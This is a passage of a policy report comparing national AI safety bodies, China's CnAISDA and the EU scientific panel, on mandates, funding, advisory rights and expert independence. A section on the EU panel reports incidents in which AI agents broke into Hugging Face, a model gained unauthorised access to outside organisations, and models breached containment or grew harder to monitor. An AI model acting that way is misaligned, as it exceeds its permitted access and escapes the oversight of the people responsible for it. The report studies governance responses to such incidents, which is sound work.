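This affects what the bodies can do. Canada's office has signed a memorandum with the AI company Cohere, a C$1 million research partnership with the British institute and an agreement with Australia. In October 2026 the Canadian and British governments renewed their cooperation and planned regular exchanges on frontier AI and its evaluation, with sensitive reports sent through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's channels (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). CnAISDA has announced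 no such agreement, and a foreign government could hardly share intelligence with a coalition that has no known signatory.

The mandates differ less sharply. CnAISDA wrote its own published purpose and its six Paris proposals. No public Chinese law or decree assigns it tasks, whereas South Korea's institute appears in a statute and the others have at least a government announcement that assigns them work. A purpose that CnAISDA wrote itself is easy to change and does not oblige officials to help.

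China's funding arrangements differ from those of the other countries less than one might expect. Canada has a clear budget line and publishes the agreement behind it. Singapore's figure covers much more than AI safety, and the French, Japanese and Indian amounts are hard to isolate. A network can evidently function when its funding goes through its members, but the partner organisations still incur costs. According to *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026), Amii had to build a five-person team during 2025 before it could contribute much to the Canadian institute. In Canada, it is fairly clear who pays for such teams.

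Contrary to the usual expectation, the Chinese association stands out for how openly its experts discuss catastrophic risks, and also for having no assigned work on them. Canada began with more immediate risks, India with local needs and Singapore with a broad programme on testing and content. In 2025 Kim thought institutes around the world were moving from theoretical threats posed by frontier models to security risks such as malicious use.

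A loose design does not by itself explain why China is outside the international network of institutes. Five of the other six countries in the comparison were founding members, and none of those five had built a large testing agency like Britain's. The lack of a responsible public office may have made entry harder for China, but its relations with the United States probably matter more.

### Slow work and unclear responsibility

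Critics of these arrangements say that coordination takes time, because every partner has its own priorities and approval procedures. They also say that when several organisations share a task, it can be hard to tell who is at fault if nobody does it.

The publication dates give the first objection some support. INESIA took 22 months to publish its first work. The first blog post on the Canadian institute's web page, on what evaluators should report about their tests, appeared in July 2026, 20 months after the launch. India was still describing tools under development 14 months after its announcement. The British institute, by contrast, published its findings on Mythos in six days.

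But Canada did more in those 20 months than publish a first blog post. CIFAR's programme announced ten grants within seven months of the launch, and the research agenda on synthetic content appeared a month later. By February 2025 Canada had also helped publish joint test results for the Paris summit. Networks have been fairly quick to award grants and contribute to joint projects, but slower to publish substantial tests of frontier models under the institute's own name.

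Spending was also slow. If CIFAR spread its C$27 million evenly over five years, it would spend C$5.4 million a year, but it awarded less than half of that in the first year. Some delay is normal in a new grant programme, and part of the money must go on administration and later extensions. France has had a similar problem on a larger scale. The national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), found that by the middle of 2025 the state had used only 35 per cent of the funds allocated to the 2023–2025 phase of its AI strategy. The court blamed the slow start of most schemes and called the governance of AI policy complex, although it also found several examples of successful coordination. INESIA is a small and late part of that strategy, so the findings show the conditions it works in more than its own performance.

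The scarcity of published tests may have other causes, such as small budgets and secrecy. The Canadian institute's original budget averages C$10 million a year, a small fraction of the British institute's, and a single agency with that money would also have struggled to test every leading model. Kim said that South Korea's institute would not disclose its evaluation results to outsiders, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. That institute has one host and one director, so coordination among partners is not the reason for its secrecy. Judging these institutes by their publications underrates those that report privately to companies or ministries.

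The second objection is better founded, particularly in France. Three organisations produced the report on cybersecurity, and a partly different group of four released PANAME. The two steering bodies also have different jobs. A defence secretariat has reason to keep the details of a dangerous ability secret, while a directorate for enterprise wants companies to adopt AI with confidence and may prefer to publish reassuring results. If they disagree about a finding, an outsider cannot easily tell whose view will prevail. The prime minister could settle the disagreement, but only serious disputes go that high.

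Japan divides responsibility more clearly, with projects going to the steering committee and policy to the Cabinet Office council, but this has added layers of administration. A council of 12 ministries can make sure that a warning about AI in hospitals reaches the health ministry, but it is much less suited to deciding over a weekend what to do about a new model.

In Canada, responsibility is clear for routine work but less so when something goes wrong. Solomon answers in Parliament for the institute and its budget, CIFAR answers for the choice of projects, and the researchers answer for their results. This is an ordinary and sensible way to fund science because it keeps ministers from choosing the findings. But suppose a CIFAR-funded team discovered that a popular model gives dangerous help with a biological weapon. The team could publish or stay silent, CIFAR could pass on the news, and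 the ministry's office could alert its partners abroad, but it isn't obvious which of them would have a duty to act first.

A public office therefore improves on CnAISDA's arrangement without removing the problem. It gives outsiders someone to ask and someone who can sign agreements, but it does not by itself supply a team that can test a new model within days. The Canadian government seems to recognise this. When it renewed its partnership with Britain, it described the partnership as combining Canadian strength in research with British expertise in testing, and the two governments agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

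## What a secretariat and written advisory rights change

A public office like Canada's gives foreign partners someone to contact, but it takes time and money to build. China's leading AI safety experts already know the officials they want to persuade. If Andrew Yao and Xue Lan can get a hearing without a charter, a director or a staff, it is unclear what these would add.

A body can have a secretariat without a written right to be heard, and vice versa. The British AI Security Institute, for instance, has a large staff, but no minister is legally required to answer its warnings.

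### The case for informal advice

An informal adviser can warn an official on the day a problem appears, without calling a vote or agreeing on a text. An adviser who expects no minutes can also speak more frankly, whether to admit to a guess, criticise a ministry or take back an earlier opinion, and the official can ask basic questions without embarrassment.

Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA's governmental status as "deliberately ambiguous". They say this helps experts with close ties to officials gain a platform abroad while keeping their positions at home. The ambiguity also lets these experts discuss a red line with foreign scientists without committing Beijing to it.

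British experience also offers some support. Andy Burnham replied to the AI Security Institute's letter within a day, though no law required him to, and a formal right to a reply could hardly have made him respond faster.

### The case for an office and a duty to reply

Personal access ends when the person leaves. Jade Leung stepped down as the British prime minister's adviser in September 2026, but two months later the institute could still write to the prime minister because it had directors whose job was to do so. It isn't clear who would take over Yao's or Xue's contacts for CnAISDA if either retired.

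An office also keeps records. When the letter and the reply are on file, a successor can check whether a warning proved right and what officials did about it. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can make the same check on Zheng Nanning's lecture to the Politburo.

A duty to reply puts some pressure on officials. An official who has to give reasons for rejecting advice must at least read it and take a position, and others can then dispute the reasons. But formal advice also has drawbacks. A committee may weaken a warning until most members can accept it, and a government can consult its experts to delay a decision.

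### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has set out both the secretariat and the advisory rights in law. Article 68 of its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

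The European Commission recruits the scientific panel's members through an open call. Its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) sought 60 people, the most the rules allow. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one listed field, such as testing models, measuring computing power, or emergent dangers like deception and self-replication. At least four-fifths of members must be nationals of EU countries or their partners in the European Economic Area. Each of those countries gets at least one seat if a suitable candidate applies, and none gets more than three. Members serve renewable two-year terms.

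The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, along with an Advisory Forum that has seats for companies and civil society, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's list of panel members includes Yoshua Bengio, and eleven members in all come from outside the EU and its partner countries. One of the eleven, Zhijing Jin, is listed under China, but members serve in a personal capacity, so she does not represent the Chinese government.

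Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and also leads a safety programme with Zeng Yi at the World Internet Conference. The University of Cambridge names five panel members who hold or have held positions at the research centre where he works. So even an open call with national quotas drew partly on people who knew one another.

During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one. They must declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the past five years, as well as current investments and any relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations. A former employee of an AI company can join after declaring the job. Zhou Bowen, one of CnAISDA's named experts, might well be ineligible for such a panel, because the laboratory he directs develops its own models.

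The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat. They manage conflicts of interest and handle requests for help from member states. They also have considerable control over the panel, which can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. It pays members for tasks the AI Office has requested, but the rules do not seem to provide pay for warnings that members prepare on their own initiative.

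### How a qualified alert works

The panel's most distinctive right is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can do so when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

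An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members prepare a text with the facts, their reasons and a contact at the company. They do not need the AI Office's permission to start.
2. At least a simple majority of all members, 31 out of 60, votes to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert once it is complete. If the office asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
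4. The office either closes the alert or starts formal measures, after telling the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or ask for changes.
5. If it starts measures, the secretariat appoints three panel members to advise on them.

The AI Office must therefore decide on an alert, but it does not have to agree with it. Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The regulation also does not require the office to explain why it has closed an alert.

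The member leading a task can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a company if a third of the panel, 20 members, agrees. The office again has two weeks to respond. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why, which, oddly, it does not have to do when it rejects a warning. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on these requests.

### The panel's first six months

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full investigative powers. But it appointed no members until June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could exercise the right to send alerts.

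The first serious test came after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, met the panel at a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement.

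The first requests had already gone out by then. After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether any had affected the EU and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission also asked whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject in October, so its members may have prompted the question, though researchers elsewhere were raising it too.

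The Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November does not mention a qualified alert, and none appears to have been made public since. The panel's known influence has come from ordinary consultation, which mildly supports the view that access matters more than rights. But its experts had that access because they belonged to an official panel, and the AI Office could include their questions in a formal request under the Act. CnAISDA's experts have no comparable way to question a Chinese company.

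How much the panel's rights can achieve also depends on what the AI Act covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Constantin, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. It reports that some lawyers think the Act does not apply to such testing because of its research exemption. If they are right, the AI Office could receive a well-founded alert about an unreleased model, process it on time and still be unable to act.

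### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, has a secretariat but no right to a reply. Its second main edition came out in February 2026, again chaired by Yoshua Bengio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) states that more than 100 independent experts contributed and together had full discretion over its content.

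Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the EU each nominated one representative. The panel advises the chair on content, but Bengio (2026) says that it "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses a particular policy. A government that disliked a finding could therefore ask its nominee to dispute the evidence, but it had no written right to remove the passage.

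The secretariat at the British AI Security Institute provides operational support, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. This gives over 100 busy authors an office to keep the project moving. One government supplies that office, even though the chair and the writers control the text. Other countries have accepted this so far, probably in part because Britain put the experts' control over the content in writing.

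China nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition, most likely Zeng Yi, who had sat on the panel for the previous edition. His name is in the list of authors, directly before that of Liming Zhu, whom the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) identifies as Australia's representative on the panel. *2026年国际人工智能安全报告* (Bengio, 2026) again lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who helped write the first full report, as a contributor.

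This kind of participation suits China because it could send one respected scientist without relying on CnAISDA, naming a responsible ministry or promising to follow the findings. The 2026 report went to governments as evidence, and none has to respond to it.

### The five questions applied to six bodies

The table compares CnAISDA, four national bodies and the EU panel on the same five questions. "Unknown" means that no public document gives a clear answer.

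| Body | Who employs the experts? | Who runs the daily work? | Who pays? | Who may decide in its name? | Who must respond to its advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA (China) | Member institutions | Tsinghua is the contact point; secretariat unknown | Unknown; perhaps the members | Unknown; no named director | Nobody, as far as is known |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Mostly the institute itself | Its own staff | The government, £66 million a year | Two directors, under ministers | Nobody |
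| CAISI (United States) | The Commerce Department, through NIST | Its own staff within NIST | The government, about $10 million in 2026 | An acting director, under the Commerce Department | Nobody; it can only recommend |
| INESIA (France) | Four member organisations | The members, under two steering bodies; separate secretariat unknown | Members and a state investment plan; separate budget unknown | The steering bodies; signatory unknown | Unknown |
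| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | Largely the organisations that lend staff | A secretariat at a public agency | The government; annual budget unknown | The director for projects; a Cabinet Office council reviews policy | Unknown; projects go to the council in reports |
| EU scientific panel | Mostly universities and public or non-profit bodies | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre | The Commission, for requested tasks and travel | Its members, by majority vote for an alert | The AI Office, within two weeks |

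The EU panel and CnAISDA are most alike in relying on experts who keep their jobs elsewhere, many of them in universities. CnAISDA could therefore adopt a secretariat, a voting rule and a deadline for replies without hiring its professors away from Tsinghua. Unlike the EU panel, it has no single regulator to receive its alerts, because several Chinese ministries share authority over AI.

Britain's institute has the most money and staff, but Britain does no better than the United States in the last column. A law requiring a minister to answer the institute's serious warnings would cost very little compared with the institute's budget, and it would matter most under a prime minister less interested in AI than Burnham.

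### An invented request for a joint test

In this invented example, an AI safety institute in a small country wants to find out whether a new model, "Lantern", can plan an attack on a company network. The developer offers Lantern only online, with safeguards switched on. The test needs a version with weaker safeguards, two testers from a partner body and a signed agreement on who may see the results. The institute sends the same letter to China, Britain and France. In each case, Lantern's developer is a company in the country that receives the letter, which keeps the cases comparable.

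In China, the letter goes to CnAISDA's address at Tsinghua. When the association launched, DigiChina found many dead links on its website, so the sender might prefer to write directly to Xue Lan. He could reply quickly and suggest CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both of which have testers. The head of either could presumably sign for that institution, but nobody is publicly known to have the power to sign for the association. The chosen member would probably pay for its own staff and computers, and it would have to ask the developer for the model. CAICT's ties to industry might help, but neither body is known to have a right to demand it. A ministry might also want to approve sending the results abroad, and the foreign institute would not know which ministry to ask.

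In Britain, the institute's staff would answer, and its directors could assign two testers and pay for them from the budget. The directors could probably sign a technical agreement themselves, though a treaty-like commitment would go to a minister. Staff could also draw on past cases. Geopolitechs noted that the British and American institutes had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 together by early 2025. But they would still need the developer's consent, and the test would end if the company refused to weaken the safeguards.

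In France, the letter could go to either of INESIA's two steering bodies. For a test of hacking ability, they would probably turn to ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, which would use its own staff and perhaps borrow specialists from Inria. ANSSI could sign for its own work, but it is not public who signs for the network as a whole. The steering bodies would also have to decide how much to keep secret. INESIA has no known power to make the developer hand over the model. The European Commission has the power to evaluate general-purpose models and can appoint a member of the scientific panel to do it, but it holds those powers to enforce EU law and could not simply lend them to a foreign institute for an experiment.

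If the person handling the request left after six weeks, a colleague in London or at ANSSI could open the file and carry on. At Tsinghua, this would depend on whether Xue's institute had kept the correspondence and regarded it as the association's business. The institute may well do both, since it has staff and years of foreign partnerships, but an outsider could not count on it.

In this case an office helps most with the signature and the handover. It helps much less with getting access to the model, because the developer can refuse all three bodies. Personal standing might even work better there, since a company founder who studied under Yao could agree to a request from him after refusing one from a civil servant.

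### What would settle the question

Several developments in China would reveal more about CnAISDA than another conference. A published charter could show who may speak for it and whether any ministry has to consider its advice. A named director would give foreigners someone to hold to a promise. The title could be honorary, though, so a signature on an agreement would be stronger evidence. A budget line in the accounts of Tsinghua or a ministry would show that someone expected CnAISDA to do regular work.

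Later events would be better evidence than the documents of whether formal structure matters. If a new CnAISDA secretariat arranged joint tests that the same professors had failed to arrange before, the case for formal structure would be much stronger. If the association stayed as it is and Yao or Xue still obtained a binding limit on dangerous models, structure would look far less important, at least in China.

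Europe may provide an answer sooner, because the EU panel's rights come with deadlines. The panel's first qualified alert will show whether the AI Office decides within two weeks, and whether it then opens an investigation or closes the matter. A rejected alert would be especially informative if the model later caused the harm the panel had warned about. But outsiders might not learn of the rejection for a long time. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it may withhold those that would reveal business secrets or the Union's strategic interests.

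## Whether experts close to the state can give independent advice

Requiring a government to respond to advice achieves little if its advisers are too cautious to write it. Advisers on AI can be independent in three ways, but few are independent in all three.

Experts are independent of the government if they can contradict officials without risking a post or a grant. They are independent of developers if they gain nothing when a company's or laboratory's model passes a test. Independence from national interest matters most in talks with foreigners, who need to know whether they are hearing a professional opinion or a country's position.

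Experts who have no financial stake in AI companies may not be independent of the state. A British tester who owns no shares in an AI company still works for a minister, and a Tsinghua professor with no reason to favour Alibaba over DeepSeek may not want to embarrass China at a conference abroad.

### Why access and independence pull against each other

In *Judgment Under Siege*, the Harvard scholar Sheila Jasanoff (2005) describes an unwritten contract between American scientists and their government after the Second World War. The government offered money and freedom in return for knowledge and technical skill, but the freedom was never complete. Officials today mostly influence which questions scientists can pursue and when anyone asks for their advice, and seldom tell them what to believe.

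Jasanoff also argues that officials now mostly want judgement from experts, because many of the risks they face have no single correct assessment. One such judgement is how much delay a small chance of losing control of AI would justify. Other scientists can check an adviser's facts, but a judgement can be slanted without containing a false statement. She therefore wants the public to be able to examine the knowledge, the experts and the institution that gives the advice. Most countries' rules cover only one or two of these and tend to neglect the institution.

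In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff summarises her earlier book, *The Fifth Branch*, as arguing that the boundary between science and policy takes shape while advice is being given, rather than being fixed in advance. An adviser whom officials consult every month helps to draw that boundary, but also learns what they are willing to hear.

In China, the trade-off between influence and independence depends partly on the type of institution. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, divides Chinese think tanks into three groups. Those inside ministries have the most direct effect on policy and the least freedom in their research, although insiders may argue quite openly in private. CAICT and CCID fit this description. University centres like Tsinghua's have more choice over their work, but the university's Party committee can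 usually veto an activity. Independent institutes have the least influence and need an official sponsor to stay registered. One of the best known, the Unirule Institute of Economics, had to close in 2019.

Xufeng Zhu, who has written a book on experts in Chinese policymaking, likewise finds that influence depends on access, which only some experts have. An expert who wants to change policy therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

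Experts close to the state can still disagree. The expert committee of China's family planning agency included people who had helped design the one-child policy and people who wanted to relax it, and they argued both in public and in closed meetings. But the agency had appointed all of them, and the members with better political connections had more effect on the outcome.

### The Party's place in university leadership

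Article 39 of China's Higher Education Law requires the presidents of state universities to work under the leadership of Party committees (English text published by CERNET, the national education network). In practice, each university has a president and a Party secretary, according to *Solving Agency Problems in Chinese Universities* (Kaiser, 2026). The Party committee has the formal power to make decisions, including on staff, teaching and research, and the president, who is often also the deputy Party secretary, carries them out. At 31 universities, including Tsinghua, the Party's Central Committee has the final say over who becomes president and Party secretary.

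In early 2024, Tsinghua merged the offices of its president and its Party committee, according to Times Higher Education's *Party strengthens control of Chinese university administration*.

The Party also influences the careers of ordinary academics. Since 2017, universities have had to run a Party department that oversees academics. Professional ethics is the top criterion in their annual assessments, and official codes define it to include support for the Party's leadership. A bad result can block a promotion. Kaiser, who interviewed 25 scholars, is less certain how strictly universities apply this criterion. Assessors have some discretion, and they also want good research.

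None of this shows that the Party decides what Tsinghua's professors say about AI. Andrew Yao, a dean with a Turing Award, has little to gain from another promotion. A junior researcher who wants to publish an embarrassing result about a national champion has much more to lose. But even high rank doesn't fully protect an expert. Asia Society notes that Liu Guozhi, who once led the military's science and technology commission, lost his membership in the Chinese Academy of Sciences in March 2026, during a purge of the armed forces. His case had no known connection with AI safety.

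### Laboratories that build the kind of models they test

Two CnAISDA members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), develop large models and test models for safety. Developers have a reason to be lenient when they test their own models and harsh when they test their rivals'. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory and chairs the standards committee's working group on AI safety, could help write a standard that his own laboratory's models would have to meet.

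The usual defence is that people who build models know best how to test them. Outsiders can repeat some of the work, since the Shanghai laboratory used public testing software and anyone can download many of the Chinese models it tested. A biased result would be fairly easy to expose on an open model, and much harder on a closed one.

China has already had a similar dispute over genetically modified crops. The national committee that approved GM rice and maize consisted largely of specialists in genetic modification, and critics objected that some had commercial interests. One member lost his seat after public complaints. A 2019 State Council decree requires experts consulted on major government decisions to be independent, neutral and free of conflicts of interest. It is unclear whether the decree covers anything CnAISDA does, and the association has not published its experts' shareholdings,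 consultancies or research funding.

### Yao's warning beside the official language of 2024

On 4 July 2024, Yao told the Shanghai conference that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about advanced AI. Chinese officials were talking about the subject very differently at the time. Three days earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account from Fu Ying's own centre. Two weeks after the speech, the Third Plenum adopted a clause on AI oversight, which officials explained in terms of jobs, privacy and international norms.

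The gap between Yao's views and the government's was narrower in diplomacy. The year before, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. But no Chinese official was publicly predicting the end of humanity, so Yao was not repeating a government position.

Yao also didn't criticise a Chinese company or ask a ministry to stop anything; his warning was about people in general. Xi Jinping's public letter praising his scientific work appeared at around the same time, which suggests that a scientist could speak like this and remain in favour. Yao continued to give warnings after CnAISDA's launch, and MIRI quotes him as saying that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". This is good evidence that he can describe a danger in his own words, but much weaker evidence about whether he could blame his government for it.

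### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

On 10 February 2025, the day before CnAISDA's launch, Fu and Bengio appeared on the same panel in Paris. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked Bengio for his "very, very long" safety report, whose Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and admitted she had not finished it. She then defended open-source AI, which others can inspect and improve, saying it gives people a better chance of finding and fixing problems, whereas the secrecy of the big American companies "makes people nervous".

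Bengio replied that criminals can misuse open models too. He conceded that problems were easier to find in China's DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI keeps secret.

Fu's argument can be read as a scientific judgement. Many computer scientists believe open software is safer because more people check it. Bengio accepted part of the point, and Fu acknowledged that openness has risks. She presented her argument as the view of China's academics and companies.

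Fu's support for open source can equally be read as a national position. She is a diplomat by training, and China's leading developers were known for open models. Zhao reports in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that Fu used DeepSeek as an example. According to Tsinghua CISS, Fu also said that open source fits "the Chinese belief" in developing AI to benefit the people, and she accused the United States of trying to block China's technological progress.

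Fu's motives can't be determined from the panel, because the safety argument and China's commercial interest supported the same position. A case where the two conflict would reveal more, such as Z.ai's decision in the summer of 2026 to delay the open release of a model on safety grounds. If Fu publicly supported such delays, it would be easier to believe that she puts safety first.

She and Bengio were talking about different stages. Outsiders may well find a flaw sooner in an open model, but the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Openness therefore helps more with flaws that users want to fix than with abilities that criminals want to keep.

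Bengio also has government ties. The British institute supports his report, and the Canadian government funds his research. But China plainly has a commercial stake in Fu's view of open models, while neither Britain nor Canada has an obvious commercial stake in Bengio's.

### Public disagreement in 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to open disagreement with Chinese policy came in October 2025, with the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, at least until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely. The institute's newsletter lists Yao among the signatories (Future of Life Institute), and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Zhang Ya-Qin, who co-founded the International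 Dialogues on AI Safety with Yao and others.

The two men publicly supported a ban that China's government has not proposed. Signing the statement was probably fairly safe, because it didn't mention China and the companies best known for pursuing superintelligence at the time were American.

In June 2026 the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which Yao leads, announced on its website that he had signed the dialogues' London declaration. The declaration addressed its demands to states in general. The institute, which is part of Tsinghua University, is unlikely to have publicised his signature if it had expected trouble over it.

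None of CnAISDA's known experts appears to have publicly criticised a specific Chinese decision on AI in these two years. They could have criticised, for example, the lack of a general AI law or the voluntary status of most safety frameworks.

An expert's public silence is weak evidence that they privately agree with the government. MERICS finds that Chinese think tanks give candid advice internally but increasingly have to use official talking points with foreigners, even in unofficial dialogues. Some of their researchers are unhappy about this, it finds. A foreign scientist in such a dialogue may therefore hear a more cautious version of what a Chinese colleague tells a ministry.

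### Company ties and political removals in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, recruit people from the companies whose models they test. A former OpenAI researcher knows where a model is likely to fail, but may also own shares in OpenAI, have friends there, or hope to return.

Shares are the easiest of these to deal with, because a recruit can sell them, as Ian Hogarth did. American federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter in which they, or a company they are negotiating a job with, have a financial interest. British civil servants have to declare relevant interests to their department and may need approval for a new job after they leave. These rules do little about a tester who only hopes for a job offer in two years' time.

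The EU can set stricter conditions for its scientific panel because most members are academics. A testing institute that excluded everyone who had worked at an AI company would lose many of its best people.

Governments can also use a company connection to justify removing someone, as seems to have happened to Collin Burns at CAISI. Singer and colleagues note that the American institute's founding director had already resigned soon after the change of president in 2025. The circumstances differed, but anyone who takes the post now knows how insecure it is and may hesitate to send the White House an unwelcome result.

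University employment avoids some of this, since a minister can't usually dismiss a professor in Toronto or Oxford. But professors need grants. Jasanoff cites the journalist Daniel Greenberg, who found that American scientists had become a lobby for public money and sometimes exaggerated what their research could deliver. An AI researcher may have to please a funding agency or a company that provides computing power. Still, academics risk less by offending one of their several funders than public employees do by offending their only employer.

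### The US Entity List and contact with Chinese experts

Foreign governments also affect how independent Chinese experts can be. The United States put BAAI on its Entity List with effect from 25 March 2025, two months after Biden left office, although Asia Society attributes the listing to the Biden administration. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BAAI was listed because it had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes".

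The notice contains no supporting evidence, and BAAI rejected the decision. It called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. That description omits that the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed its creation. Cheng (2025) reports in the Chinese state media article *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also pointed to its published research and its part in international dialogues on AI safety.

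Exporters now need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by American export rules, and officials refuse applications by default. The requirement also covers re-exports and some goods made abroad with American technology, so an institute in London or Singapore may have to check whether it needs a licence too. The listing could last a long time, because the committee in charge can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

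AI Frontiers expects the listing to discourage even conversations, though the listing does not forbid them. A public lecture is unlikely to cause trouble, but sharing an unpublished test program might. A university lawyer who is unsure will probably advise against a meeting.

In March 2026, such caution extended to NeurIPS, one of the leading AI research conferences, whose organisers announced that they would no longer accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* lists Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected. BAAI would presumably have been barred too.

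The organisers reversed the decision after four days and apologised. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), they had meant to exclude only people and groups on a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists. By then the China Association for Science and Technology, a large state-linked body, had stopped paying for scholars to attend. It also refused to count papers from that year's conference in applications for its projects, Yicai Global (2026) reports. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing, either from conviction or because refusing was safer.

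Chinese researchers therefore came under pressure from both sides. Foreign colleagues and journals give a scientist a reputation that doesn't depend on the Party or a ministry. When those contacts shrink, the scientist relies more on domestic patrons. An export control meant to weaken China's military may also make Chinese safety experts less independent. This effect is hard to measure, and American officials may think the control is worthwhile despite it.

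### What would show independence

Published dissent is the best evidence that an expert is independent of a government. The evidence is strongest when the expert explains what is wrong with a specific decision and keeps their post afterwards. Publishing adverse findings about domestic models is evidence of independence from both developers and national interest. Disclosing experts' interests helps others judge which findings to check again, though it doesn't show whether the experts are honest.

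| Place | Published dissent from government policy | Adverse findings about domestic models | Disclosed interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yao signed a call for a ban his government has not proposed; no known criticism of a specific decision | Limited: the Shanghai laboratory published risk results for Chinese models, none above its red lines | None known for CnAISDA |
| Britain | None known from staff; the directors' November 2026 letter warned ministers without opposing their policy | Yes: serious gaps in every leading model tested, though most belong to foreign companies | Internal declarations; Hogarth's sale of shares is public |
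| United States | None known from CAISI's staff | Limited: its most prominent published criticism concerns Chinese models | Senior officials file public financial reports; most other declarations are confidential |
| European Union | None known from the scientific panel as a body | None known from the panel | Yes: the Commission publishes panel members' declarations |
| France | None known | None clear | None known for INESIA as a whole |
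| Canada | None known | None clear | None known for the institute as a whole |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India | None known | None known; South Korea's institute keeps its results from outsiders | None known |

Britain's good record on adverse findings is partly luck, because its institute mostly tests American models and a bad result rarely hurts a British-owned company. The EU panel will be in the same position as long as the Commission's main cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. A critical report on Mistral from the French institute, or on Cohere from the Canadian one, would be stronger evidence of independence from national interest.

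Independent advice is harder to give in China and the United States than elsewhere because most of the leading developers are based there. Government-linked bodies in both countries find it easier to publish unfavourable findings about the other country's models. CAISI has criticised DeepSeek and Moonshot in detail, but its agreements with American companies keep much of what it knows about their unreleased models private. The Shanghai laboratory at least tested Chinese and foreign models with the same methods and published both sets of results.

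The lack of disclosure would be the easiest problem to fix. CnAISDA could list its experts' company posts, shares and research funding on the website that already names them, and it would not need a budget or a director to do this.
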